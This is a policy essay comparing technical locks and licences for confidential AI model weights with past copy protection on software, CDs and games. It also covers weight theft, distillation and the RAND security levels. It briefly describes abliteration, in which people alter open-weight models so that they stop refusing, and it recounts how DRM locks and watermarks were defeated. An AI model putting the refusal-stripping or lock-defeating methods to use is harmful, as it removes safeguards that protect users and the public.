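# Technical protection versus licensing for confidential AI model weights

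## Confidential model weights and the ways to protect them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A large model has billions of them, and together they encode what the model has learned, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone may download and run it. Weights are confidential when the developer keeps them secret or gives them only to chosen recipients. Most customers use a confidential model without receiving its weights, by sending requests over the internet to machines the developer controls.

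That arrangement fails when the model has to run on hardware that somebody else controls. The developer can then put a technical lock on the weights, which is any software or hardware measure that stops the holder from copying or running them without permission. Or the developer can share them under a licence, which permits use on stated terms that the law enforces after a breach, and trust the recipient to comply. Software companies, record labels and game publishers faced much the same choice long before AI developers did.

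### What a copied file is worth

Weights are stored in one or more files, whose size depends on how many parameters the model has and how precisely the developer stores each one. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A ten-gigabit-per-second line can transfer it in about 13 minutes, since eight trillion bits at ten billion bits a second take 800 seconds.

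Producing a model's weights is far harder than copying them. By a common rule of thumb, training a model that uses N parameters for each token (a word or a piece of one) on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, while generating one token takes about 2N. Training therefore takes about as much computation as generating 3D tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that comes to 45 trillion tokens of output. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training bill and pays only for the output they want. They also avoid expenses that the formula leaves out, such as salaries, data collection and failed training runs.

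Someone who has the file also needs the model's design, meaning how the numbers fit into layers and the order in which the computer multiplies them, and enough chips to run it. Neither is much of an obstacle to a well-funded thief. Software for running models is public, the names and shapes of the arrays in the file often reveal much of the design, and anyone can rent chips.

Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the know-how for building the next model. RAND, an American research institute, has also studied how to protect these "algorithmic insights", and its researchers judge them harder to guard than weights because they are spread around an organisation. Weights are vulnerable because they are all in one place, so a thief who copies them successfully once has the complete set.

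The owner also loses control over what people do with the model. Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News notes that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. People who run the weights on their own machines avoid that oversight, and they can also alter the model so that it stops refusing requests, which is known as abliteration. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", and Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. There is no obvious reason why a stolen model would be an exception.

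### How weights come to sit on other people's machines

Even the most closed developers share custody of their weights to some degree. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* (2023) quotes a statement in which OpenAI named Microsoft as its technology partner. OpenAI also said that it gave third parties access through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model, so that the weights would "remain controlled". Few AI companies own all the data centres they use. When they rent, the cloud company's staff control the building and its machines.

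More companies can have access to a model than its owner realises. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, had two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts, and *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. In the second, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines, reached those machines the next day and ran their own workload on them. A customer who had left a model with Fireworks was therefore also relying on the security of a cloud provider with which it may have had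 no contract.

In on-site deployment, the developer installs the model on hardware in the customer's building. This serves customers, such as some banks and government agencies, that cannot or will not send their data to an outside cloud. Google offers its Gemini models this way and relies on confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Early access is a less formal arrangement in which a customer or research group receives a copy of the model before release to test or adapt it. A model that has to work without a network connection, such as one in a phone or car, is stored in the product itself, so every buyer receives a copy.

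These arrangements differ most in how many people hold the file and whether the owner could identify them. A developer with one cloud partner knows whom to contact or sue. A contract is less useful when the model ships in a million phones, because the developer doesn't know who holds the file.

### Theft, leak and distillation

People use "stealing a model" to describe three different events. Weight theft means obtaining a copy of the weights without permission, by breaking in or through an insider. In a leak, someone who held the weights lawfully passes them on or publishes them. The best-known disclosures of restricted weights, those of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu, were leaks. In distillation, a rival copies some of the model's abilities without taking the weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers.

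American politicians tend to conflate distillation with theft of the weights. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* reported that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, both described Chinese companies' distillation of American models as "stealing". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Distillation needs no access to the weights, so even perfect protection of the weights file would not prevent it. How much it yields is uncertain. Transformer pointed out that nobody outside the company knows how much of the ability of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. Still, distillation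 is cheaper than stealing the weights for a company that wants a competitive product and does not need an exact copy.

Criminals also steal access to models without copying the weights. Greig describes a wave of "LLMjacking", in which thieves hijack a company's paid access to a language model and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. The victim can stop this by cancelling the stolen credentials, but has no such remedy once weights are copied.

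### Locks, licences, trust and custody

Technical locks act before a thief has a usable copy of the weights. The simplest is encryption, which makes a stolen file useless without the key. RAND's list of security controls for AI systems puts encrypting the weights and restricting access to authorised staff first among the measures for protecting them. Another lock is a cap on outgoing traffic. A terabyte takes 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit line but more than nine days at ten megabits a second, which gives the defenders time to notice.

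However, a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because an ordinary processor cannot multiply encrypted numbers at a useful speed. Whoever controls the machine at that moment may be able to read the weights. This matters little in the developer's own data centre but a great deal in a customer's building. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this exposure.

A licence or contract sets out what the holder of the weights may do, and it is useful mainly after a breach, when the owner can go to court. Before then it can only deter, and how well it deters depends on whether the owner could find the culprit and whether the culprit has something to lose. A fingerprint, a hidden mark that differs from one customer's copy to the next, helps the owner find the culprit by tracing a leaked copy to the customer who received it, but it does not get the copy back.

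Relying on trust means choosing carefully who holds the weights, so it also acts before any copying happens, and it places little burden on honest users. A cloud company that earns large sums from hosting AI models would ruin that business by stealing one. But an organisation is only as trustworthy as the people in it who can access the weights. American senators raised this concern with nine companies in April 2026. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they asked Amazon how it vets and monitors staff with privileged access, and how many Chinese nationals have direct or indirect access to weights.

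Physical custody means keeping control of the hardware itself, through measures such as a guarded room, a sealed server, or having the owner's own staff operate it. It prevents copying but requires guards and travel. In on-site deployment, the developer has by definition given up most of this control.

In practice, owners combine technical protection with licensing, and a customer with a locked server will normally have signed a contract as well. Protection that works after copying cannot recall a file that has spread, whereas protection that works beforehand takes money and effort every day, even when nobody is trying to steal the weights.

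### Who might steal weights, and who has

How much protection model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sorts attackers into five classes: amateurs, professionals looking for an easy target, cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders, the routine operations of states with leading cyber forces, and those same states' highest-priority operations. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes. A developer at SL3 can probably stop a syndicate or an insider but should not expect to stop a state. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls against 31 highly feasible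 attack vectors. The controls are adapted from a standard US government catalogue, and developers are meant to be able to put them in place step by step within six to twelve months.

The politicians who write to AI companies are mostly worried about the two classes above that. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent letters to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for a description of their defences. Khanna thinks China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one such theft, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the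 Reuters report that first described the letters, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation by Chinese companies, but that few thefts of weights are known.

The Fireworks break-ins, which came to light after Khanna wrote, may add one. Inc. Russia and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, both list model weights among the data affected. None of the coverage identifies the models, and much of Fireworks' business is running open-weight models, so the files may have been customers' adaptations of public models. The attackers in the first break-in were criminals after money, which puts them in RAND's second or third class. There is little reason to read the episode as the theft of a leading laboratory's secret weights.

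A short list of known thefts is weak evidence that few have happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so an owner may never discover the theft, and an owner who does has commercial reasons to keep quiet. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the senators' letters asked whether the companies can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they have a policy of telling the US government when they detect a security threat.

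There is so little evidence that people can look at the same facts and disagree about whether to put technical locks on weights held outside the developer's premises. Supporters of locks argue that copies cannot be recalled, so one careless or dishonest holder is enough to lose the secret permanently. Those who prefer to rely on licences and well-chosen holders reply that locks burden every honest customer, that determined attackers tend to get past them, and that a rival can distil the model without access to the file.

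## Business software companies drop copy protection, 1986

Makers of business software for personal computers also argued over technical protection and licensing in the 1980s. They began by copy-protecting their disks, but in 1986 and 1987 the largest of them removed the protection and relied more heavily on licences, lawsuits and paid support. There is a good deal of truth in the usual lesson that copy protection annoys honest customers without stopping dishonest ones, but it depended on who the customers were.

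### How the locks worked

Programs came on floppy disks, which anyone could copy with the commands supplied with the computer. One simple form of protection was to remove those commands. In *Apple SSAFE Project*, Arkley (1979) told colleagues at Apple about a modified Apple II operating system that could run programs but not load, save or list them. The modification changed only 11 bytes, and Arkley expected it to stop anyone who could not program in assembly language, the language closest to the machine's own instructions.

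A key disk gave stronger protection. When the program started, it checked the original disk for something that ordinary copying did not reproduce, and it would not run if that was missing. The customer therefore had to put the original disk in the drive every time, even after copying the program to a hard disk.

One way to prevent copying was to put a deliberate fault on the disk. A disk stores data in sectors, each with a checksum, a number calculated from the sector's contents that shows whether they are intact. According to the OS/2 Museum, a website on the history of PC software, a PC's disk controller always calculated the checksum itself, so it could not write a wrong one. The factory could write a wrong checksum, which made the sector unreadable. A program that found an unreadable sector in the expected place could treat the disk as an original, because a copy made on a normal PC would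 not have the fault.

A dongle is a small device plugged into the computer that provides the copy protection previously built into the disk. The European Patent Office's *Software Security System* (1987) describes one built into the end of an ordinary cable. The program sends the dongle a pattern of data, the dongle returns a different pattern, and the program stops if that pattern doesn't match the one it has stored. Customers could copy the disk as often as they liked, but only one computer at a time could use the dongle.

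The weakness of both methods is that the program does the checking, so someone who can alter the program can remove the check. *Hardware protection against software piracy*, an article from 1984, proposed that the seller encrypt each copy for a particular computer, and that a hardware unit attached to that computer decrypt and run parts of the program. Deleting a check would then achieve little, because the thief would still lack part of the program. Ordinary office software of the 1980s did not have this level of protection, but confidential computing rests on a similar idea.

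### What the locks cost paying customers

Floppy disks wear out, so a business that depended on a program needed a spare copy. American law had allowed owners to make an archival copy since 1980, but copy protection prevented it. smoliva's blog post *Computer Chronicles Revisited 29* recounts a television discussion of the problem from January 1985. Gary Kildall, who ran the software company Digital Research and co-hosted the programme, said he could not get some programs onto his own hard disk. When he complained, the publishers told him they feared losing control over distribution.

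Customers bought copying programs to get around copy protection. Locksmith, a program for the Apple II, copied a disk bit by bit, including its copy protection, in eight to ten minutes. Its maker said that schools were among the largest users, because teachers did not want to hand pupils their only copy of an expensive program. Donald Larson, who worked for Locksmith's publisher, recalled that the company would not publish the settings for copying a program if its seller gave customers a free backup or replacement disk. Some software executives who called to complain changed their minds when they heard this. Pirates also used copying programs, but at least part of the demand came from people who had paid for their software.

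Copy protection also malfunctioned. Dan Bricklin, co-creator of the spreadsheet VisiCalc, described one case in the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), where software executives and trade association staff looked back on the period. The first version of VisiCalc's copy protection tried to write over the disk it was running from. A write-protect tab was supposed to keep the original safe, so that only copies would be ruined. But Apple had not properly tested the switch that detected the tab. Many drives ignored the tab, and genuine disks began to fail.

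Replacing a computer could also cause trouble. Only the unprotected version of Sidekick, a desk-accessory program from Borland, worked on IBM's PCjr. Each such problem could lead to a call to the seller, and phone support was usually free then. Bricklin understood that the cost of these calls was one reason companies dropped copy protection.

Pirates had few of these problems. A columnist in COMPUTE! (1986) claimed that anyone willing to spend half an hour could break virtually any copy-protection scheme, after which every further copy was unprotected. A teenage pirate on Kildall's programme showed an unlocked copy of DB Master, a database program he described as "protected like crazy". Kildall, however, doubted that his 15-year-old son and his son's friends, who were copying software, could have done so without ready-made unlocking tools. A lock that an expert can break may still stop people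 without the skill or tools, at least until an expert shares the result.

### The two prices of Sidekick

Early in 1985, Borland advertised Sidekick at $55 with copy protection and $85 without, so buyers would have to pay $30, or 55 per cent, more to avoid the inconvenience.

Anyone who bought Borland's unlocked version for $85 thought avoiding the lock was worth at least $30. Those who bought the locked version for $55 presumably did not, or did not know what the lock would involve. Without sales figures, it is impossible to tell how many customers chose each version. Borland may also have charged more for the unlocked disk because it feared piracy, since the buyer's friends could easily copy it. Still, the offer shows that Borland expected some people to pay much more for a product whose only advantage was that it had no lock.

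The prices also show roughly what the lock had to achieve. Copying a disk cost Borland very little, so at $55 it had to sell 55 per cent more copies to match its revenue at $85. The lower price would have attracted some extra buyers anyway, but a lock would have had to turn many pirates into customers to make up the difference by itself.

### From the common standard to unlocked disks

Lotus, whose spreadsheet 1-2-3 was the leading business program of the time, was the hardest of the large companies to persuade. In a July 1985 interview, transcribed in Computer Ads from the Past's *ComputerWorld Interviews Lotus' Mitch Kapor (1985)*, Lotus founder Mitch Kapor said he might let large customers remove the copy protection if they took responsibility for preventing illegal copies. "Protection could be partly contractual," he said. But he would not abandon copy protection altogether, and he thought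 a site licence, which covers all of a customer's machines, could only make sense for organisations with perhaps 500 or 1,000 computers.

For everyone else, Kapor hoped for better copy protection. The Association of Data Processing Service Organizations (ADAPSO), a trade body, was working on a common hardware standard that software companies could adopt voluntarily. Each program would come with a key that fitted a port on the computer. Customers could move the key between machines and use one program at home and at work, which most existing copy protection made difficult. Kapor said that Apple was donating technology, that Hewlett-Packard was involved, and that building the port into a computer would add almost nothing to its cost. Some large customers also liked the idea because it would help them control the software in their own offices.

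BusinessWeek's *A Software Anti-Piracy Plan Gets the Heave-Ho* (4 August 1986) reported that ADAPSO was dropping the standard because it went against the trend in the industry. The plan, which was never tried, would have given buyers a memory chip along with their diskette.

About a week later, Lotus said it would let about 400 of its biggest customers remove the codes from software they already had. This looks very much like Kapor's bargain of the year before. On 19 August Ashton-Tate, which made the dBASE database programs, went further and removed copy protection from all its products for all customers. The Los Angeles Times article *Ashton-Tate Ends Copy Protection* described the company as the last major software developer to drop the codes at least partially. Existing customers could exchange a protected program for an unprotected one for $45, or for free if they had bought it after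 5 July.

Most Lotus customers had to wait longer for software without copy protection. In *Lotus Finally Drops Copy Protection*, Warner (1987) reported in September 1987 that the next versions of 1-2-3 and its sister program Symphony would be unprotected. Lotus had no plans to remove copy protection from the versions already on sale.

The companies said they dropped copy protection because customers had complained. Ashton-Tate (1986) mentioned the difficulty of installing and backing up programs on a hard disk. It also said that illegal copying was increasing and that it would enforce its copyrights vigorously. By the time Lotus followed, competition was another reason. An analyst told Warner that Lotus had to respond to Microsoft's Excel and Borland's Quattro, two forthcoming spreadsheets without copy protection. At the 2004 workshop, one speaker said he had heard that the Department of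 Defense forced the change by refusing to buy protected software from Lotus, but he asked for a historian to check the story, and it remains unconfirmed.

### Support, lawsuits and audits

Ashton-Tate announced the end of its copy protection together with a new range of paid support. Buyers got 90 days of free telephone help and could then pay up to $150 a year for each product. Large companies could pay $4,000 a year for their own service representative, a toll-free number and previews of new products. Ashton-Tate's *Corporate Support and Services Program* (1986) shows that the corporate plan grew out of one the company had introduced in April 1985. An analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times said that mainframe software companies earned as much as 15 per cent of their revenue from support and service.

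Support gave people a reason to own a legal copy. Sellers could ask callers to prove they had bought the program, although the newspaper noted that companies with widely copied products struggled to screen out pirates. Even the teenager on Kildall's programme said he and his friends bought the programs they used a lot, to get the manuals and the help.

Legal action against illegal copying began before companies dropped copy protection. In January 1986 Ashton-Tate was already working with the Department of Commerce against illegal copying abroad (Ashton-Tate, 1986). In December it sued Softsave, a Vancouver company that allegedly copied business programs and rented them out for $15. Lotus, Microsoft and four other companies joined the suit. Ashton-Tate (1986) reported that a court order allowed its lawyers to search the premises and take illegal software and customer lists.

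In November 1987 more than 60 customs officers in Hong Kong raided nine sites, arrested ten people and seized over 20,000 counterfeit manuals and disks. The need to copy manuals evidently did not stop the pirates. The officers acted on information from seven American companies that had examined the whole trade, from printing to export. In Ashton-Tate's *Seven U.S. Companies Take Action to Fight Software Copyright Infringement* (1987), its chief executive, Edward Esber, claimed that pirates sold ten counterfeits in Hong Kong for every genuine copy.

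Audits worked best against office copying. ADAPSO had first appealed to conscience. Its brochure *Thou Shalt Not Dupe* (1984) told readers that copying was a crime and "simply wrong". When some members found a clear violation and wanted to sue, others objected because the company at fault was an important customer of theirs, and ADAPSO did nothing. The Software Publishers Association (SPA), a newer trade body, did not have this problem.

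Its founder, Ken Wasch, told the workshop about the first case. In 1988 the SPA heard that the car rental company Hertz was using unlicensed software in Oklahoma City, and asked to inspect every computer there. Hertz agreed, to avoid a lawsuit from Microsoft, Lotus and others. Forty or fifty people checked about 500 machines against the purchase records overnight. At two in the morning Hertz's lawyer offered $70,000 to end the inspection. Wasch refused, and the final penalty was about $30,000, because 96 per cent of the software was legal.

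At its peak the SPA collected about $3.5 million a year in settlements from these audits. In 15 years it took only one case to trial. It won, and the company then went bankrupt. Wasch believed that fear of an audit also led many companies to buy licences they would not otherwise have bought. He ran the programme, so he is not a neutral judge, but his explanation is plausible. A dissatisfied employee could report a company, the company had assets to lose, and its own records would show how many copies it had paid for.

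### How far the usual lesson holds

Bricklin told the workshop that sales of all the protected products rose after their makers removed the copy protection, and that there had been piracy with or without it. He was recalling events from 18 years earlier and gave no figures, and sales in that market were rising anyway.

Ashton-Tate's accounts are a slightly better check. Its revenue was $49 million in the three months before it dropped copy protection. The nine-month total it published in December implies about $58 million for the next three months, most of which came after the protection was gone. The change clearly did not ruin the company. But these figures don't show that it increased sales, because Ashton-Tate was growing quickly, was charging for upgrades and had arranged to buy another software company that summer.

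Some customers wanted to keep copy protection. Warner quoted a manager at the Bank of New England who worried that careless staff would copy 1-2-3 instead of buying it, and who said copy protection helped control them. A manager at Eaton Corporation said it was harder to keep track of the company's several thousand copies of Lotus programs when people could copy the disks freely. He had been satisfied with the less intrusive lock that Lotus had recently introduced. Users often resented the key disk in particular, and a company legally responsible for its employees' copying had some reason to want a less troublesome lock.

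Lotus did not give up technical measures completely. The new version of 1-2-3 that it had promised to sell without copy protection came out in 1989 with a mild form of it. Before using the installation disk, the buyer had to enter a name, company and serial number. The OS/2 Museum explains that the installer accepted these details only if it found a deliberately unreadable sector, and then reformatted that part of the disk. The buyer could then back up the disk easily, but any copy of the program installed from it displayed the buyer's name each time it started. This visible fingerprint discouraged people from passing on copies but did not inconvenience the owner. A skilled programmer could remove the name, since the key for decoding it was on the disk. Lotus's scheme disappeared in the 1990s, when customers wanted to install programs over a network.

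The legal approach had limits too. In the early 1990s, Oscar Schachter, another workshop participant, had clients with around ten employees who all shared one copy of each program. Wasch's association spent $250,000 pursuing pirates in Malaysia and found that hundreds more were ready to replace them. It rarely pursued home users, because suing them cost more than it brought in. Licences worked well with large American companies but much less well with everyone else, which is one reason games publishers kept using copy protection long after the spreadsheet companies stopped.

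### Why dongles survived in specialist software

Dongles never became common in office software, but they lasted in expensive specialist products, including programs for engineering design, audio production and hotel management. This suggests that copy protection was not simply a mistake, since competition should then have driven it out of those markets too.

Price is probably the largest part of the explanation. Suppose a lock costs the seller $30 per customer, whether in hardware, support calls or a lower price. For a program that sells for $495, the price a workshop participant gave for 1-2-3, the lock has to increase sales by about 6.5 per cent to pay for itself. AutoCAD, a design program, cost $2,850 in September 1987, and at that price an increase of just over 1 per cent is enough. The calculation assumes that a lock costs the same for both products, but the real cost is higher if a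 broken dongle leaves a design office idle for two days.

The number of customers also matters. A company with a few thousand can replace faulty dongles and help each customer move to a new machine, but Lotus had about a million customers in 1985. One workshop speaker said that people still used copy protection "for low volume". Specialist software also tends to have fewer rivals, so an irritated customer cannot easily switch to an unlocked alternative, whereas 1-2-3 users could by 1987. Many of the buyers are small firms, which audits tended to miss.

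A dongle is also less of a nuisance than a key disk, because it lets customers make backups and use a hard disk. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ADAPSO's standard offered the same advantages to the mass market and still failed.

A developer that installs a confidential AI model in a few customers' buildings is closer to a seller of specialist software than to Lotus. Each customer pays a lot, and the developer can afford to look after them individually. But these customers are often large, identifiable organisations that respond to contracts and audits. Hertz resolved its case by paying for the unlicensed copies, but payment would not make leaked weights secret again.

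## Copy protection on music and games: harm to buyers and effect on sales

Record labels and games publishers sold mainly to households, which nobody could audit, and called their copy protection digital rights management (DRM). Their experience provides better evidence than that of the spreadsheet companies. Sony BMG's 2005 compact discs did a great deal of harm to buyers, and two researchers have since estimated how sales changed when a label removed its DRM and when pirates broke the DRM on games.

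### What Sony BMG's discs did to a computer

Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, put one of two copy-protection programs on about 22 million CDs. About 20 million carried SunnComm's MediaMax, and the rest carried First4Internet's XCP. Counts of the XCP discs range from about 2 million to more than 4.7 million, possibly because some are of discs sold and others are of discs made.

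A music CD has to play in an ordinary CD player, so Sony BMG could not encrypt its discs and had to rely on software that ran on the buyer's computer. *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (Halderman and Felten, 2006) describes how the two programs it used, XCP and MediaMax, worked. The discs used autorun, a Windows feature that started whatever program a newly inserted disc specified, to install a driver that sat between the CD drive and all other software. When another program tried to read a protected disc, XCP replaced the music with random noise, and MediaMax distorted it until it sounded like a badly scratched record. Buyers could listen on the computer through a player supplied on the disc, which typically let them burn three copies of the album.

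MediaMax installed its driver before showing the licence agreement, and left it there if the buyer clicked "decline". In some cases, if a buyer who had declined later inserted a MediaMax disc again, the driver then ran permanently. XCP waited for the buyer to accept its agreement, then installed the copy protection along with a rootkit that the agreement did not mention. A rootkit is software that hides other software from the computer's owner. This one changed four basic Windows functions to hide any file, process or setting whose name began with a certain five-character prefix, even from an administrator.

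These protections stopped very few determined copiers. Holding down the Shift key while inserting the disc kept autorun from starting, as did covering the disc's outer edge, where the software was stored, with tape or felt-tip pen. XCP did not run on Apple computers at all. Someone who wanted more than three copies could save the computer's state, burn a copy and then restore the saved state, which erased the player's record of that copy.

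MediaMax also hid a mark in the music itself, which the driver used to recognise protected discs. Halderman and Felten worked out the mark's structure by comparing releases of a single album, Velvet Revolver's *Contraband*. The European and Japanese releases were identical, but the American one, the only release with MediaMax, differed slightly in the places that held the mark. Converting the songs to MP3 and burning them back to a disc removed the mark, as did changing one bit in each of 30 places. The mark did not distinguish one customer from another, as a fingerprint in model weights does, but the same method of attack works on fingerprints, because people who hold two differently marked copies of a file can compare them to find the marks.

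Halderman and Felten doubted that Sony BMG ever expected to keep its music off file-sharing networks, because one unlocked copy was enough to supply everybody and every commercially valuable song appeared on the networks by its release date. They thought the label had the more modest aim of stopping people from copying discs for friends, who might then buy their own. The label could also hope to charge separately for uses that a normal CD allowed for free. This is the best argument for the discs, and it is plausible, since many people would never have heard of the Shift key trick. But nobody has shown that the protection sold any extra CDs.

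### Discovery, malware and recall

Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, found the rootkit by accident on one of his own machines while testing a rootkit detector he had helped write. He traced it to a Sony BMG disc and published his findings on his blog on 31 October 2005.

Malicious software used the rootkit almost at once, and the first virus to hide behind it appeared on 10 November. Attackers normally need administrator rights to install a rootkit, but on a computer with XCP they only had to give a malicious file a name with the right prefix. Halderman and Felten counted at least two Trojan horses, programs disguised as harmless ones, that used this trick.

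Sony BMG handled the first complaints badly. Thomas Hesse, the head of its digital business, asked on the radio why people should care about a rootkit when most of them did not know what one was. To remove XCP, buyers had to fill in an online form, wait days for an email, fill in a second form, install more software, and wait for another email with a link. The removal program worked only for a limited time on one computer, so anyone who played an XCP disc again had to start over.

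The uninstallers were more dangerous than the programs they removed. Both left behind a component that let any web page download and run code on the computer, without checking where the code came from. A buyer who had removed the copy protection could therefore lose control of the computer by visiting a malicious website. Halderman and Felten suspected that the vendors chose this method over an ordinary download because it let them change or withdraw the uninstaller later.

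In mid-November Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs from shops and offered buyers unprotected replacements. Two weeks later, investigators for New York's attorney general still found XCP discs on sale. The recall covered only about a tenth of the affected discs, because most used MediaMax instead. Texas sued under its new spyware law, and class actions followed in New York and California. Sony BMG's settlement with Texas included $750,000 in legal fees. In January 2007 it also settled with the US Federal Trade Commission. It agreed to pay up to $150 to repair a computer damaged in an attempt to remove the software, to print any copying limits clearly on the packaging, and to install no software without the buyer's permission. By then it was giving up copy protection on CDs.

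Part of the explanation is who made the software. First4Internet and SunnComm were start-ups with little reputation to lose, and their software became more attractive to other labels with each computer it was installed on. They therefore had reason to install it aggressively and make it hard to remove. Sony BMG, which had a famous name, bore most of the damage but probably did not understand the programs well enough to object. A developer that buys protection for its model weights from an outside supplier could find itself in a similar position.

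### Five costs to legitimate users

Sony BMG's discs provide examples of most of the ways in which a lock can hurt people who have paid:

- Buyers can lose functions they would otherwise have had. The players on the discs could not transfer songs to Apple's iPod, by far the most popular portable player. Sony BMG itself sent customers instructions for getting round the problem, which involved burning the songs to a blank CD and copying them from there. The result had no copy protection at all.
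- They can lose access to what they bought when the seller closes a server. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, warns of this for music downloads in general, without naming a service that closed. Halderman and Felten considered a design that would have blocked every protected disc unless the software could reach the vendor's server. A bankruptcy would then have locked people out of their own CDs. Neither XCP nor MediaMax went that far.
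- The lock can slow the computer down. Russinovich found that XCP ran constantly in the background and used up processing power even when no protected disc was playing.
- It can open new security holes. Besides the rootkit and the uninstallers, MediaMax let any user of a shared computer replace its program files with malicious ones, which would then run with the next listener's privileges. Sony BMG issued a patch, but on a computer where an attacker had already replaced the file, applying the patch ran the malicious code.
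- It can reduce privacy. Each time someone inserted a protected disc, the player contacted a server run by Sony or SunnComm and sent a code identifying the album. The server could record the album, the time and the listener's internet address, although the vendors had made statements to the contrary.

As with office software, people who copied the songs illegally escaped these problems.

### When EMI unlocked its downloads

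Songs sold online also had copy protection (DRM), backed since 1998 by an American law against tools for breaking it. A customer who bought a song from Apple's iTunes store in 2003 could put it on any iPod in the household but would have had trouble moving it to another computer. In April 2007 EMI, the smallest of the four major labels in Zhang's sample, announced that it would sell its whole catalogue without DRM. The other three, Sony, Universal and Warner, did not fully drop DRM until April 2009.

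Laurina Zhang used the two-year gap as a natural experiment. She collected monthly American sales figures for 5,864 albums by 634 artists from all four companies. She then compared the change in EMI's online sales after April 2007 with the change at the other three over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. The other labels' sales show what would probably have happened to EMI's if it had kept copy protection. She controlled for lasting differences between albums, market-wide changes in each month, each album's age and its sales in shops.

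Zhang found that removing DRM increased an album's digital sales by about 10 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 3 to 18 per cent. Her other full-sample estimates ranged from 9 to 13 per cent. Barney Wragg, who had run EMI's digital business, told her that the company had itself seen a rise of about 10 per cent.

The gain was very uneven. Albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years gained 30 per cent, and those under 100,000 gained 24 per cent. The 2016 journal version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* raises the figure for low-selling albums to 40 per cent. For albums that had sold more than a million, the best estimate was a fall of about 8 per cent, but anything from a fall of nearly a third to a rise of nearly a quarter would fit the data. The study included too few of these hits to show whether unlocking them harmed sales.

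Zhang argues that people discover obscure music through friends, which locks made harder, whereas they already knew the hits from the radio. She tested this on artists such as Al Green, who had recorded for both EMI and Universal. If people were discovering these artists through their newly unlocked EMI albums, they might also buy the artists' older albums from other labels, which were still locked. Sales of the low sellers among those older albums rose by 20 to 27 per cent, which is good evidence that people were discovering the artists and not just finding unlocked albums more convenient. However, sales fell by about 19 per cent for the other-label albums that had sold between 100,000 and a million copies. Discovery does not explain that fall, so something else may have been affecting these artists' sales.

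The estimate also rests on one company, EMI, which removed DRM in 2007, so anything else that changed at EMI that year could have affected the result. The other labels put part of their catalogues on Amazon without DRM later in 2007, which makes the comparison less clear and probably makes the estimate too low. However, EMI's sales started to rise before Amazon's store opened. Zhang had no piracy figures and does not claim that piracy stayed the same.

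The 10 per cent is also an average that counts every album equally, regardless of how many copies it sold, so EMI's total revenue may not have risen by 10 per cent. Albums that had sold more than a million copies made up over 69 per cent of all sales in the sample. A small percentage fall in their sales could therefore outweigh a large percentage rise among the rest. Zhang estimates that EMI sold about 815,000 extra albums, worth more than $8 million, but her estimate excludes albums that had sold more than 500,000 copies.

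Her sample contains no album released after 2006, so every EMI album in it had been out for at least three months when EMI dropped its locks, and most had been out for years. The locks had also never covered most copies in circulation. An average album in the sample sold about 3,440 copies a month in shops and the equivalent of 330 online, and the great majority of CDs had no protection. Anyone could copy an EMI album from a CD and put it on a file-sharing network, so a lock on the download could do almost nothing to keep the album off those networks.

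### When pirates cracked new games

A new computer game differs because there may be no unlocked copy anywhere on the day it goes on sale. Many publishers protect new games with Denuvo, a commercial system made by Irdeto. It works until somebody produces a crack, an altered copy of the game that runs without the protection. William Volckmann, an economist and mathematician at the University of North Carolina, studied how cracks affected sales.

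He examined 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so he estimated them from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of people playing, as KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains. He then compared games that pirates had cracked with similar uncracked games, week by week after release.

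The comparison is fair only if pirates do not favor games that would have sold unusually badly or well anyway. Volckmann looked for characteristics that predicted an early crack and found none. Neither price nor user ratings made a difference, according to heise online's *Games*. However, TechSpot limits the finding to games that cracking groups were interested in, among which the timing looked random. Their interest may depend on how popular they expect a game to be.

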